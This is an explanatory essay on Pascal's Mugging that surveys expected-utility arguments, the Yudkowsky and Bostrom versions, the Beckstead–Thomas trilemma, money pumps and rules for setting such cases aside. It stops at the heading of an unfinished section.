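# Can a rational agent be immune to Pascal's Mugging without ad hoc rules?

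## What is Pascal's Mugging, and why does expected-utility reasoning say to pay?

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks you for something small, usually the money in your wallet. He promises an enormous benefit if you pay, or threatens an enormous harm if you don't, but gives no good evidence that he can bring it about. Nearly everyone would refuse. Yet on the standard account of rational choice, large enough stakes make up for almost any amount of doubt, and the stranger can name stakes as large as he likes. It seems to follow that a rational person would hand over the money.

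It is hard to justify refusing the mugger with a reason that also works in ordinary decisions, where people routinely weigh unlikely outcomes and are right to do so. Without such a reason, the refusal looks ad hoc, because the only support for the rule behind it is that it gives the desired answer in this case.

### A one-dollar bet

In decision theory, an outcome's utility measures how much an agent values it, and its probability measures how confident she is that it will occur. An option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives a small example. A game costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility to you. Playing leaves you two units up with probability ½ and one unit down with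 probability ½, so its expected utility is (2 × ½) − (1 × ½) = ½. Not playing is worth 0, so you should play. If the prize were two dollars, the expected utility of playing would also be 0, and you could do either.

The units can stand for dollars, pleasure, other people's lives, or strength of preference. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker who faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. She values carrying an umbrella and staying dry at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with her hands free at 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4. The mugger exploits the fact that anyone who chooses by expected utility has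 to care how much better one outcome is than another.

One defence of choosing by expected utility is that if you take the same bet over and over, your average gain per bet will very probably settle near the bet's expected utility. This is a good reason to use expected utility in roulette, but it gives little support in a mugging, because nobody lives long enough to average out a bet that they would win once in ten quadrillion tries.

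The other defence starts from conditions on sensible preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the four that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in 1944. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If she likes A at least as well as B and B at least as well as C, she likes A at least as well as C (transitivity). If she ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good to her as B (continuity). Mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers (independence). An agent who meets all four conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function.

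Continuity implies that some mixture of losing the wallet for nothing and losing it but receiving a huge reward is exactly as good as keeping the wallet. So some chance of the reward, short of certainty, is worth the price. How small that chance can be depends on how good rewards can get. If the agent has unbounded utility, meaning that for any outcome another is better by any amount you name, then any chance above zero is enough, given a large enough reward. If the price is worth *c* and the probability of payment is *p*, a reward worth more than *c*/*p* has an expected value greater than *c*, so expected-utility reasoning favours paying. Unbounded utility is not an exotic assumption. Someone has it if they think that each further life saved matters as much as the last, provided there is no limit to the number of lives that could be at stake.

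### Five dollars against 3^^^^3 lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky named and first stated the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A man says that unless you give him five dollars, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix (the computer simulation in which we unknowingly live) to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

The carets are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows make a tower of powers, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers high, and writing it out in ordinary digits would take far more material than the known universe contains. The number 3^^^^3 comes from building about 3^^^3 towers of threes in succession, where the number each tower produces is the height of the next.

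Yet the number takes only six characters to write, and a very short program could compute it with unlimited time and memory. This matters because some theorists follow Occam's razor and give simpler hypotheses higher priors. A prior is the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence at hand. Solomonoff induction, the best-known way of making the razor exact, measures simplicity by the length in bits of the shortest program that encodes the hypothesis. The prior is 2 to the power of minus that length, so each extra bit halves it, and twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable.

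Yudkowsky grants that the mugger's claim is much more complex than the English words suggest. It requires a world outside ours that can run arbitrarily large computations, and a man inside ours who is in constant contact with an operator out there. Specifying all of that takes many bits, so the prior is minute. But the complexity penalty depends only on the program's length, not on its running time or memory use, so a bigger number of victims adds almost nothing to the penalty. If one more arrow adds ten bits, the prior drops by a factor of about a thousand, while the stake goes from 3^^^3 lives to 3^^^^3.

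Yudkowsky's illustration is a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by this fraction still gives, near enough, 3^^^^3, because dividing by a number with a few million digits subtracts only a few million from the exponent, which is itself a tower of threes too tall to write out.

He posed this as a problem in designing an AI. Suppose someone builds one on a bounded version of Solomonoff induction, and it includes every probability in its calculations, however small. Unless the remote scenarios cancel exactly, slight differences among their probabilities will determine everything the AI does, and the fate of the Earth will barely affect the expected-utility total. A human would laugh and act on the most likely explanation, which is that the mugger is a philosopher trying to make quick money. The AI can't dismiss the offer this way,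 because it consists only of its code and has no separate common sense for recognizing that the answer is silly.

Yudkowsky also asked what standard he was using when he judged the calculation's answer to be wrong. He wondered whether it was an instinct to resist arguments that anyone could make, a dislike of plans that will most likely end in a loss, or a habit of ignoring small probabilities. He also considered lowering the prior of any hypothesis that needs a great deal of time or memory to compute, but he called this a hack and doubted that it was true. By the same reasoning, we ought to suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing. He had discussed a variant of the problem with three colleagues in the summer of 2006. He ended the post without a solution that satisfied him and invited analytic philosophers to find one.

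### The dialogue in the alley

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, in a dark alley and proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring back double its value tomorrow, or even ten times its value. Pascal declines. When asked how likely the mugger is to keep his promise, Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's value.

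Pascal can reasonably reply that the 1 in 1,000 chance was for a modest repayment. The chance of getting 20,000 livres tomorrow for the 10 in his wallet is much lower, since the man probably doesn't have that much money. As long as Pascal can lower his probability each time the offer goes up, the mugger can't persuade him to pay by raising it.

So the mugger changes the question. He now claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can produce any finite amount of utility. Before he names a reward, he asks how probable it is that he has such powers and will use them to honour *any* promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal puts the powers at one in a quadrillion, and the powers together with the honesty at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. After that only arithmetic is left. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which the two men call 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion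 happy days would be an even trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 Utils, against 1 Util for the wallet.

The surplus is 99 Utils. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands the wallet over.

By this point, Bostrom's Pascal has agreed that his utility is unbounded and that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. He has also rejected risk aversion and any discount on later happiness. The mugger remarks that he doesn't strictly need these last two concessions. If Pascal marked down distant or risky rewards by some fixed proportion, the mugger could raise his offer to compensate.

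The 10¹⁸ in Bostrom's version is far smaller than 3^^^^3, and a sane person might well give a stranger in black less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of being an Operator. She would then keep her wallet until the mugger raised his offer. Bostrom's argument depends on Pascal naming a probability before he hears the promise and sticking to it afterwards, which a reader may suspect was his mistake. Yudkowsky's agent can't avoid the problem by lowering her probability, because a formal rule fixes her prior and does not let it shrink as fast as the number of victims grows. But his version is a problem only for people who accept a rule of that sort, while Bostrom's needs no theory of priors.

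### The argument in five premises

Whether the mugger offers a reward or threatens a harm, the reasoning is the same:

1. A rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
2. The agent's utility is unbounded.
3. Whatever the mugger promises, the probability that he will deliver is above zero.
4. That probability does not fall as fast as the promised payoff rises, so for some promise the probability times the payoff is greater than the price.
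5. Nothing offsets this gain, such as an equal chance of an equal payoff for refusing.

It follows that there is some promise for which a rational agent pays. The conclusion must be true if the premises are, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

One response is to hold that utility is bounded, which limits what the mugger can offer. Another is to assign zero probability to his delivering. The agent can then refuse any offer, but she would still give him no credence after watching him perform one miracle after another, because under the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, nothing can raise a probability of zero. A third response is to look for priors on which the probability that he delivers shrinks as fast as his promises grow. Others look for an offset to his offer, such as possible gods or muggers who would reward a refusal just as richly. An agent can also give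 up maximising expected utility, for some choices or for all of them, by ignoring probabilities below a threshold or by recognising a mugging from its features and declining to calculate. An agent who finds all of these options worse than paying can accept the conclusion and pay.

These premises are widely held because they are useful in cases that have nothing to do with muggers. Changing one so that Pascal can refuse the mugger may cause trouble in other decisions, such as whether to buy insurance.

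### What the mugging is not

The name recalls Pascal's Wager, Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God. On the usual reconstruction, belief brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. If *p* is the probability that God exists, the expected utility of belief is ∞ × *p* plus something finite, which is infinite for any *p* above zero, however small. Critics have therefore objected to the use of infinite utility. Some doubt that it makes sense. An infinitely good outcome also violates the continuity condition, because any chance of it beats every finite good. And if rival gods also offer infinite rewards, it is easy to argue that they cancel out. These objections have less force against the mugging because its payoffs are finite. In the last lines of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal wonders whether he has become confused about infinite values, and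 the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite".

The St Petersburg game is more closely related to Pascal's Mugging. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed an early version in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a form in which someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads and then pays the player 2ⁿ dollars, where *n* is the number of flips. Each possible result adds one dollar to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8 and so on), so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. A player who goes by expected value should therefore pay any price to enter, although she has a three in four chance of winning no more than four dollars. Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that extra money is worth less to you the more you have. This makes the value of the original game finite, but Karl Menger showed in 1934 that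 larger prizes bring the paradox back, and modern versions pay out directly in units of utility.

The St Petersburg game has known odds, fixed by a coin, while Pascal has only his own degrees of belief about the mugger's offer. The game's expected value is infinite because it sums infinitely many outcomes. The mugger's offer has only two outcomes and an expected utility of 100, so objections to infinite sums do not help Pascal. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game for a different reason, arguing that anyone who offers it is lying about having a bank without limit. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that the paradox is contagious, because any probability above zero that the offer is genuine makes the expectation infinite again. This makes the game much like the mugging, where Pascal must also judge how likely the offer is to be genuine.

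Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, think the mugging is the deeper of the two problems. The mugger needs no coin and no proof of funds, and his offer can stand at every moment of your life. Their mugger tells the reader that the next person she talks to may secretly be him, so she ought to give that person her wallet unasked. The point seems right, and it means that refusing muggers would not solve the problem. An agent can consider hypotheses on which a trivial act has vast effects whether or not a stranger suggests them. According to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, Peter de Blanc proved that such hypotheses leave expected utility undefined for a wide class of agents with unbounded utility.

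People also use the name loosely, for any appeal to high stakes. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, objects that a mugging needs very small probabilities as well as very high stakes, and that the case for reducing the risk of human extinction is closer to the case for voting in an election. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the same site, points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million, and contrasts this with treating a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ as though it were 10²⁰ for certain. A commenter called jimrandomh, replying to *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?* (XiXiDu, 2014), used a different test. He wrote that in the original case, the size of the impact and the smallness of the probability are entangled. Pascal's first refusals in the alley illustrate this,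 because he believed the mugger less as the promise grew. The mugger won only when he found a way to make the promise grow faster than Pascal's doubt.

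## What would make refusal principled rather than ad hoc?

It is easy to write a rule that stops Pascal from paying the mugger. For example, he could resolve never to pay a man who claims to come from the Seventh Dimension. But that rule wouldn't cover a mugger who claimed to come from somewhere else, and it gives no reason for refusing either of them.

Critics have asked four things of the more serious proposals. A rule should have some support besides the fact that it blocks the mugging. Its verdict shouldn't change when someone describes the same case or divides its outcomes differently. It shouldn't lead the agent into incoherent choices. And it should still allow the everyday reasoning that leads people to wear seat belts, vote and buy insurance. These requirements come from objections that different critics have made to different proposals. They are not an agreed standard, and philosophers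 dispute some of them.

### The four tests

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal has trouble meeting the demand for independent support. He uses a formula to set the probability of each promise, whereas Bostrom's Pascal names one probability for all of them. If the mugger promises *x* days of bliss, the chance that he delivers is 1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)). Multiplying the promised days by that chance always gives less than a millionth of a day, so no promise is worth the wallet. The mugger replies that whenever he promises *x* days, 2ˣ of his colleagues will silently promise the same. Pascal's expected gain, added up over all the promises the mugger might make, now grows without limit. Pascal gives the story about the colleagues one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing an unlimited sum by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it unlimited. So he replaces *x* with 2ˣ in his formula, and the total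 shrinks to almost nothing.

The mugger accepts the mathematics but asks why Pascal should prefer the new formula to the old one. Pascal can only answer that it fits his feeling that the offer is bad. Refusing to give probabilities doesn't help, because Pascal would then have to explain which other questions he won't give probabilities for, and why.

The mugger's complaint seems fair. Pascal's conviction that he shouldn't pay is some evidence against any theory on which he should. But he had that conviction before he had the formula, so the formula gives it no further support. It would if he had derived it independently, for example from a general account of how often large promises are kept. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky had the same kind of doubt about penalising computations that need a lot of time or memory.

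In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) raise the problem of description for probability discounting, the policy of treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. Suppose someone offers you ten years of happy life with probability ½. Counted as one outcome, this is far above any sensible threshold, and you should accept. But those years could go in many slightly different ways. If the threshold is one in a million and you distinguish more than 500,000 equally likely versions, each falls below it. Under the rule, you should then ignore them all and be indifferent to an even chance of ten more happy years, even though the offer is the same and you have only divided its outcomes more finely. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule to avoid this problem, so one failure of this test doesn't necessarily rule out a whole approach.

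The usual evidence of incoherence is a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something they could have kept for free. Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps. Their preferences violate independence and continuity, two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. She concludes that the money pump based on violating independence makes discounting less plausible, and that much of her discussion of it also applies to other views that violate independence.

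A driver will probably not crash on any given trip, one vote hardly ever decides an election, and most houses never burn down. People still wear seat belts, vote and buy insurance because the stakes are large enough to make up for the small chance. The mugger reasons in the same way, so a rule against his reasoning can easily prohibit these sensible choices too. For instance, a rule that ignored the risk of each drive separately might lead someone never to wear a seat belt, although her risk over a lifetime of driving is considerable.

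Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, discuss a harder case from Kaczmarek. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives. She will release it in exchange for your wallet, but only if it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance of snow is tiny, yet handing over the wallet seems reasonable, or at least more reasonable than paying the mugger. Hájek and Jackson doubt that a low enough cut-off alone can sort the two cases correctly. One possible difference is that we know roughly how often it snows in Los Angeles, but have no record of how often Operators of the Seventh Dimension keep their word. If that difference explains people's judgments, a good rule will have to depend on where a probability comes from as well as how small it is.

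It is hard to satisfy all four demands at once. An author can always add an exception for insurance or the warlord's medicine, but each exception makes the rule look more like a list of the answers the author wanted.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how good gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive features, so even a rule that did well on all four tests would have one. In their opening example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. If it fails, you die at once. You accept. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. You keep accepting until you have made 50,000 trades.

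| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 0.99 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Predictably, you die that night, yet it is hard to find the mistake. Each trade offered ten times as much life and cut your chance of getting it by 0.1 per cent, and turning that down seems absurdly cautious. Each trade also multiplied your expected years of life by 9.99. The last ticket is worth about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ expected years, but hardly anyone would swap a certain year of life for it.

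You can respond in three ways. You can agree that each ticket is better than the one before and conclude by transitivity that the last is better than the first. If the second ticket beats the first and the first beats the certain year, then the second beats the certain year, and the same reasoning extends to the 50,000th. That makes you a fanatic, or in Beckstead and Thomas's word, reckless. You can say that at least one ticket is no better than the one before, which makes you timid. Or you can say that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up transitivity.

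A theory is fanatical if, for any finite payoff and any probability above zero, a chance of some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than getting the first payoff for certain. It is timid if, however small a drop in probability must be to count as slight, there is some payoff for which no increase in size can make up for a slight drop in its chance. The payoffs can be years of life, lives saved, or any other good that can in principle come in unlimited amounts.

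The proof starts with any payoff you can have for certain. Unless your theory is timid, a slightly smaller chance of some larger payoff is better, and a slightly smaller chance than that of a still larger payoff is better again. Finitely many such steps can lower the chance to any level above zero. By transitivity, the final gamble is better than the certain payoff. This holds for any starting payoff and any final chance above zero, so your theory is fanatical.

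Beckstead and Thomas define timidity so that an agent can't escape it by making the steps smaller and smaller, with the chance approaching, say, one in a million but never passing it. Once the chance is close to one in a million, one slight drop takes it to exactly that figure and another takes it below. An agent who refuses either drop, whatever the payoff, is treating a slight drop as something no payoff can outweigh.

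The proof doesn't use expected utility, so an agent can't avoid the trilemma by adopting a different decision rule. The mugger can exploit fanaticism in particular. If a fanatical agent gives him the same nonzero chance of keeping any promise, however large, then some promise is large enough to make her pay. She might still refuse if she believed him less as he promised more, because the trilemma takes the probabilities as given, while she has to estimate the mugger's herself. But this would protect her only from offers she could doubt. If the devil could prove that his tickets worked as advertised, she would make all 50,000 trades.

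### The cost of turning down a trade

Francis, in *Summary*, a plain-language account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, finds timidity much harder to accept when someone is choosing on behalf of others than when they are choosing for themselves. He allows that it isn't so obvious that a person should always accept a slightly greater risk of death to live ten times as long. But suppose that each ticket saves ten times as many people as the last. The expected number saved then rises almost tenfold with every trade, and it seems morally better to take another ticket no matter how many you have already taken.

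A defender of timidity could reply that the payoff was already enormous, so even a slight drop in its chance matters a great deal. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a payoff that was unlikely to begin with. A raffle has a one in ten chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. On a timid theory, this might be at least as good as a 0.099 chance of saving any number of lives, however large. A redesigned mechanism saves 10,000 people but has a one per cent failure rate, and saves 999 when it fails. This seems much better, because if the mechanism is triggered it will almost certainly save ten times as many people, and at worst it will save one fewer. A second redesign, with the same failure rate, saves 100,000 people, or 998 when it fails. After a thousand such redesigns, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails. The raffle now gives a 0.099 chance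 of saving a vast number of people, which on the timid theory is no better than the original raffle. To accept this consistently, a defender of the theory must deny that every redesign was an improvement, or else give up transitivity.

Timid theories can also make the right choice here depend on what happens in galaxies that the agent can't affect. Giving a different explanation for a theory's timidity doesn't avoid these problems. Theories that put an upper limit on utility and theories that ignore small probabilities are both timid.

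### Money pumps

The usual objection to accepting every trade while denying that the last ticket is better than the first is that people with cyclic preferences can lose money for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the 1955 example that introduced this idea. A university has offered you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. You would rather still be an associate professor at $5,500, because the post has more prestige and pays only a little less. But for the same reason, you prefer the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate professorship. A corrupt dean lets you exchange one contract for the next at $20 a time. After three exchanges, you have your original contract and are $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process.

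The devil could do the same to someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it but prefers the certain year to the 50,000th ticket. He would lead her through all the trades and then charge her a fee to get the certain year back. This works only if her preferences form a cycle. If she thinks only that the last ticket is *not better* than the certain year, without thinking it is worse, she has no reason to pay to switch back. Gustafsson has a separate argument for transitivity, but it assumes that she can compare any two gambles.

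Critics object that a sensible person would see what the dean was doing. Gustafsson agrees that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, since being cheated by someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality. He also agrees that foresight defeats the simple pump, but replies that other versions work on people who look ahead. These versions often assume that the agent reasons backwards from the final offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that she must then trust herself to choose rationally even at points she could reach only by having chosen irrationally. They argue that this problem doesn't arise when the rational move at every point ends the series.

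An agent could also make a plan and stick to it. The person on her deathbed could decide in advance to stop after ten trades, with a 99 per cent chance of ten billion years. That is a better plan than making all 50,000 trades. But when the devil makes his eleventh offer, she still thinks the new ticket is better than the one she holds, so keeping to her plan means turning down a ticket she prefers. Gustafsson rejects this kind of resolve as an answer to money pumps.

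Fanatics can't use money pumps to claim that they alone are coherent. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a pump that works on them, using the St Petersburg game with prizes in happy lives. To a fanatic, a chance to play this game is better than any finite prize. Suppose she holds a ticket to an improved version, in which every prize is one life larger. Once she learns what she has won, she will pay $100 to swap it for a ticket to the ordinary game, because whatever she has won is finite. She can foresee this, so she will pay $50 beforehand to rule out the later offer if she can. She has then paid to keep a ticket that she could have kept for free by declining both offers. The pump needs a game with infinitely many possible prizes, so Pascal's mugger, with his finite promises, could not run it, and Kosonen notes that it is debatable how much such cases tell us about finite ones.

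### A price, or an ad hoc rule?

The trilemma shows that immunity has unwelcome consequences, but not that it must be ad hoc. Whether a rule is ad hoc depends on the reasons for it, and the trilemma concerns only its consequences. A person could have excellent reasons for a timid theory and still dislike some of its results. *Tiny probabilities of great value* makes a related point about every alternative to fanaticism. Since fanaticism follows from several sets of plausible principles, anyone who rejects it must give up at least one principle from each set, however good her reasons are.

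The trilemma helps the person who refuses to pay in one respect. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that no theory gives the right answer everywhere, and that all three options are "deeply unpalatable". They are not inclined to give up transitivity themselves, but they say that becoming more confident in that option would be a fair reaction to their arguments. Hájek and Jackson likewise think the case against fanaticism is still open, since rejecting it may turn out to be worse than accepting it. So a critic who finds one odd verdict in a theory that supports refusal must still compare it with the drawbacks of paying before she can conclude that paying is more reasonable.

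The timid agent again risks relying on an ad hoc rule when she has to say which trade she would refuse. Every trade offers ten times the years for 0.999 of the chance, so the terms give her no reason to accept one and refuse another. She could say that the ticket already offers so many years that more would add almost no value, or that the chance has become too small to count. Some philosophers, including Eric Schwitzgebel, would ignore possibilities that are too outlandish, but Hájek and Jackson warn that it is notoriously difficult to say which small probabilities to ignore. It might be enough for her to give a rough region instead of an exact trade, since the line between a sensible long shot and a foolish one is vague.

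Suppose she stops at the 3,000th trade, when her chance of surviving the night is about one in twenty. If she picked that trade only because she had begun to feel uneasy, her rule is ad hoc. But if she stopped because she thinks 10²⁹⁹⁹ years already contain nearly all the good a life can hold, her rule rests on a claim about the value of a long life, which people can debate independently of Pascal's Mugging.

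## Can the agent recognise such cases and set them aside?

Most people who hear the mugger's offer see a trick and walk on without working out a probability. The pattern-matching rule makes this a policy. If a case has the features of a Pascal's Mugging, the agent sets it aside without calculating its expected utility. She can still use expected utility in all other cases, such as insurance and elections. So the rule looks like the least disruptive way to refuse the mugger, provided she can say which features count and why they should stop her from calculating.

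### How the rule works

The rule's defenders have mostly stated it in passing, in online discussions. They often compare the mugger to a swindler who emails to say that a Nigerian prince will send you a fortune if you first send him a few dollars. Their remarks add up to roughly four warning signs:

- You can't check the claim, and you will have no way to get your money back if it is false.
- The claimant chooses how large the payoff is.
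- It costs him nothing to choose a larger one.
- The probability that he will deliver is tiny.

An agent who sees all four doesn't multiply the payoff by its probability. She acts on the most likely explanation, which is that the man wants her money, and carries on as if he hadn't spoken. The size of the promise doesn't affect her decision, so the mugger gains nothing by raising it. Bostrom's Pascal loses his wallet because he agrees to name a probability and then acts on the expected value it implies. A pattern-matcher can name the same probability and keep her wallet, because she won't use it in a calculation.

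The rule therefore rejects the premise that a rational agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, but only for a limited class of cases. The agent can still give the mugger's story a nonzero probability, such as one chance in 10 quadrillion that he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, and she can raise that figure if he starts performing miracles. After enough miracles, his claim would no longer be uncheckable or improbable, so the rule would not apply.

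A strict version of the rule applies only when all four signs are present. A loose version applies to whatever reminds the agent of a mugging, which in practice often means any argument with a very large payoff. Much of the disagreement about pattern-matching comes from people defending the strict version while their critics attack the loose one.

### From a laugh to a philosophical position

In its simplest form, the rule is only a reaction. Yudkowsky felt it strongly, and wrote in *Pascal's Mugging* that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars because it seemed rational. But he didn't think the reaction settled anything. He thought he might have an answer if he could formalise the inner criterion behind it. An agent that relies on pattern-matching acts on that criterion even though it hasn't been formalised.

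In one forum exchange, a commenter suggested that an AI could learn to spot tricks the way people do. Another replied that if he rejected everything that looked like a scam, he would sometimes turn down a good offer. He recalled a television programme in which a man dressed as a tramp offered people $20 in the street, and everyone ignored him. But he agreed that blanket rejection is the safest strategy for someone who isn't clever enough to analyse an offer or doesn't want to make the effort. This is a sensible defence of the rule for agents with limited time and ability, but it leaves open what an agent who could analyse the offer should do. The defence also seems to rely on something like expected utility to justify the habit of ignoring expected utility, because "safest" is a claim about results.

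Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, gives the rule a philosophical basis. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory must be reckless, be timid or give up transitivity. Schwitzgebel says they have left out a fourth option, which is to stop treating any formal theory as the test of whether a choice is rational. Suppose everything in the observable universe is worth 10¹⁰⁰ units of utility. Under standard theory, you should press a button that will almost certainly destroy it all, as long as you see some tiny chance of a sufficiently vast gain. He thinks we should conclude that the theory fails here and decide without it.

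He thinks of decision theory as a tool for several reasons. People can reasonably use different formal theories, such as ones that treat risk differently, which they couldn't do if defying any one of them were always irrational. People also made rational choices for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone wrote down a theory, so a theory is a model of rational choice, and models simplify. Many supporters of expected utility already admit that it breaks down when expectations are infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. Similarly, quantum mechanics and general relativity are both excellent theories that look perfectly general, yet it is reasonable for physicists not to apply both to every problem.

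The comparison with physics gives Schwitzgebel only limited support, because physicists treat the conflict between their theories as an unsolved problem, while he denies that anyone can have a precise account of where decision theory stops applying. He had earlier defended a kind of probability discounting, and he now explains that he didn't mean to propose an exact threshold. He thinks the theory breaks down below some vague level of improbability, and that we can then rationally disregard its recommendations.

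Schwitzgebel's approach goes well beyond the advice to watch out for swindlers. The devil's tickets in Beckstead and Thomas's example work as advertised, so an agent looking for signs of fraud would find none and have to keep calculating. Schwitzgebel's agent can stop because the extreme numbers put her off.

### Four cases

The strict rule correctly identifies the mugger because he shows all the signs. It is harder to say how the rule treats people whose reasoning looks like his.

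Voting resembles a mugging in that a small effort gives a tiny chance of a large benefit. According to *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, your chance of casting the deciding vote is about *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is between 1 and 10, depending on how close people expect the election to be. In a close election with 100 million voters, this might be one in 10 million. If the better government would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people, your vote would have a total expected value of $1,000 to them. A loose version of the rule would reject this argument because it relies on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff. The strict version allows it because no claimant has chosen the stakes, and anyone can look up the size of the electorate.

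The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on that post, used voting to show that a small probability can't be a warning sign by itself. Suppose an election's outcome affects *N* people and your chance of deciding it is about 1/*N*. As *N* grows, the probability falls, but the product of the two stays about the same, and voting seems no less reasonable. Chappell thinks what matters is how well evidence supports the probability. Well-understood models support the figure for voting, whereas a figure for the mugger is more or less made up and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

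His distinction works well for precautions against disasters with a known frequency. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash less than once in a million flights. Airlines still pay for aircraft that can fly on one engine, and pilots practise in simulators for emergencies most of them will never face. The risk of a planet-killing asteroid is lower still, roughly one in a million to one in 10 million per century, yet most people are glad that astronomers look for them. If good astronomical data showed that a new tracking programme had a one in a trillion chance of preventing human extinction, Chappell would accept the calculation.

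A precaution against something that has never happened is harder to classify. Suppose engineers ask for a billion dollars to guard against a disaster that a new technology might cause. As in a mugging, you can't fully check their claims, the probability is low, and they get the money. But they can't make the stakes as large as they like, and they can give reasons that other engineers can examine. The strict rule doesn't apply, but Chappell's test might still count against them if their figure is mostly guesswork. The original post accepts Chappell's intuition but favours handling it with numbers. If a risk seems outlandish, it proposes that the agent lower its estimate, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then take the result at face value.

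Hampton (2025), in *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, explains why someone might hesitate to set a risk aside for lack of good evidence. Suppose you estimate the probability of one danger at 5 per cent, though it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50 per cent, and solid data puts another at 0.1 per cent. If you worried only about the second, you would be ignoring a danger that could still harm you because it is hard to study.

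The fourth case is a genuine benefactor who looks like a fraud. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives unconditional cash to poor households, has been in that position. Business Insider's *A revolutionary experiment in giving 6,000 people free money* reports that 4 to 6 per cent of people usually refused the money in the charity's East African trials, but as many as 40 per cent did in Homa Bay, Kenya. GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* attributes this to scepticism that a new organisation would give people roughly a year's salary for nothing. Some explained the money with rumours of cults and devil worship.

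Some refusals may not have been mistakes. In *The gift of free money*, Schmidt (2022) draws on interviews and ten years of visits to the area around the market town of Kaleko, where almost half of the targeted households refused the charity's money. He objects to treating refusal as a technical problem to fix, and explains it through local ideas of the economy as a matter of relationships. The case also differs from Pascal's Mugging because the charity asked for no payment and offered an ordinary sum that it had. Still, it shows that wariness can lose people money, because they may be unable to tell an honest stranger from a dishonest one until the money arrives.

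An honest Operator of the Seventh Dimension would look exactly like the mugger. He would show all four signs, so an agent following the strict rule would refuse him. A defender of the rule has to accept this, but so does anyone else who refuses to pay on the evidence Pascal had, whatever their reason.

### Drawing the line

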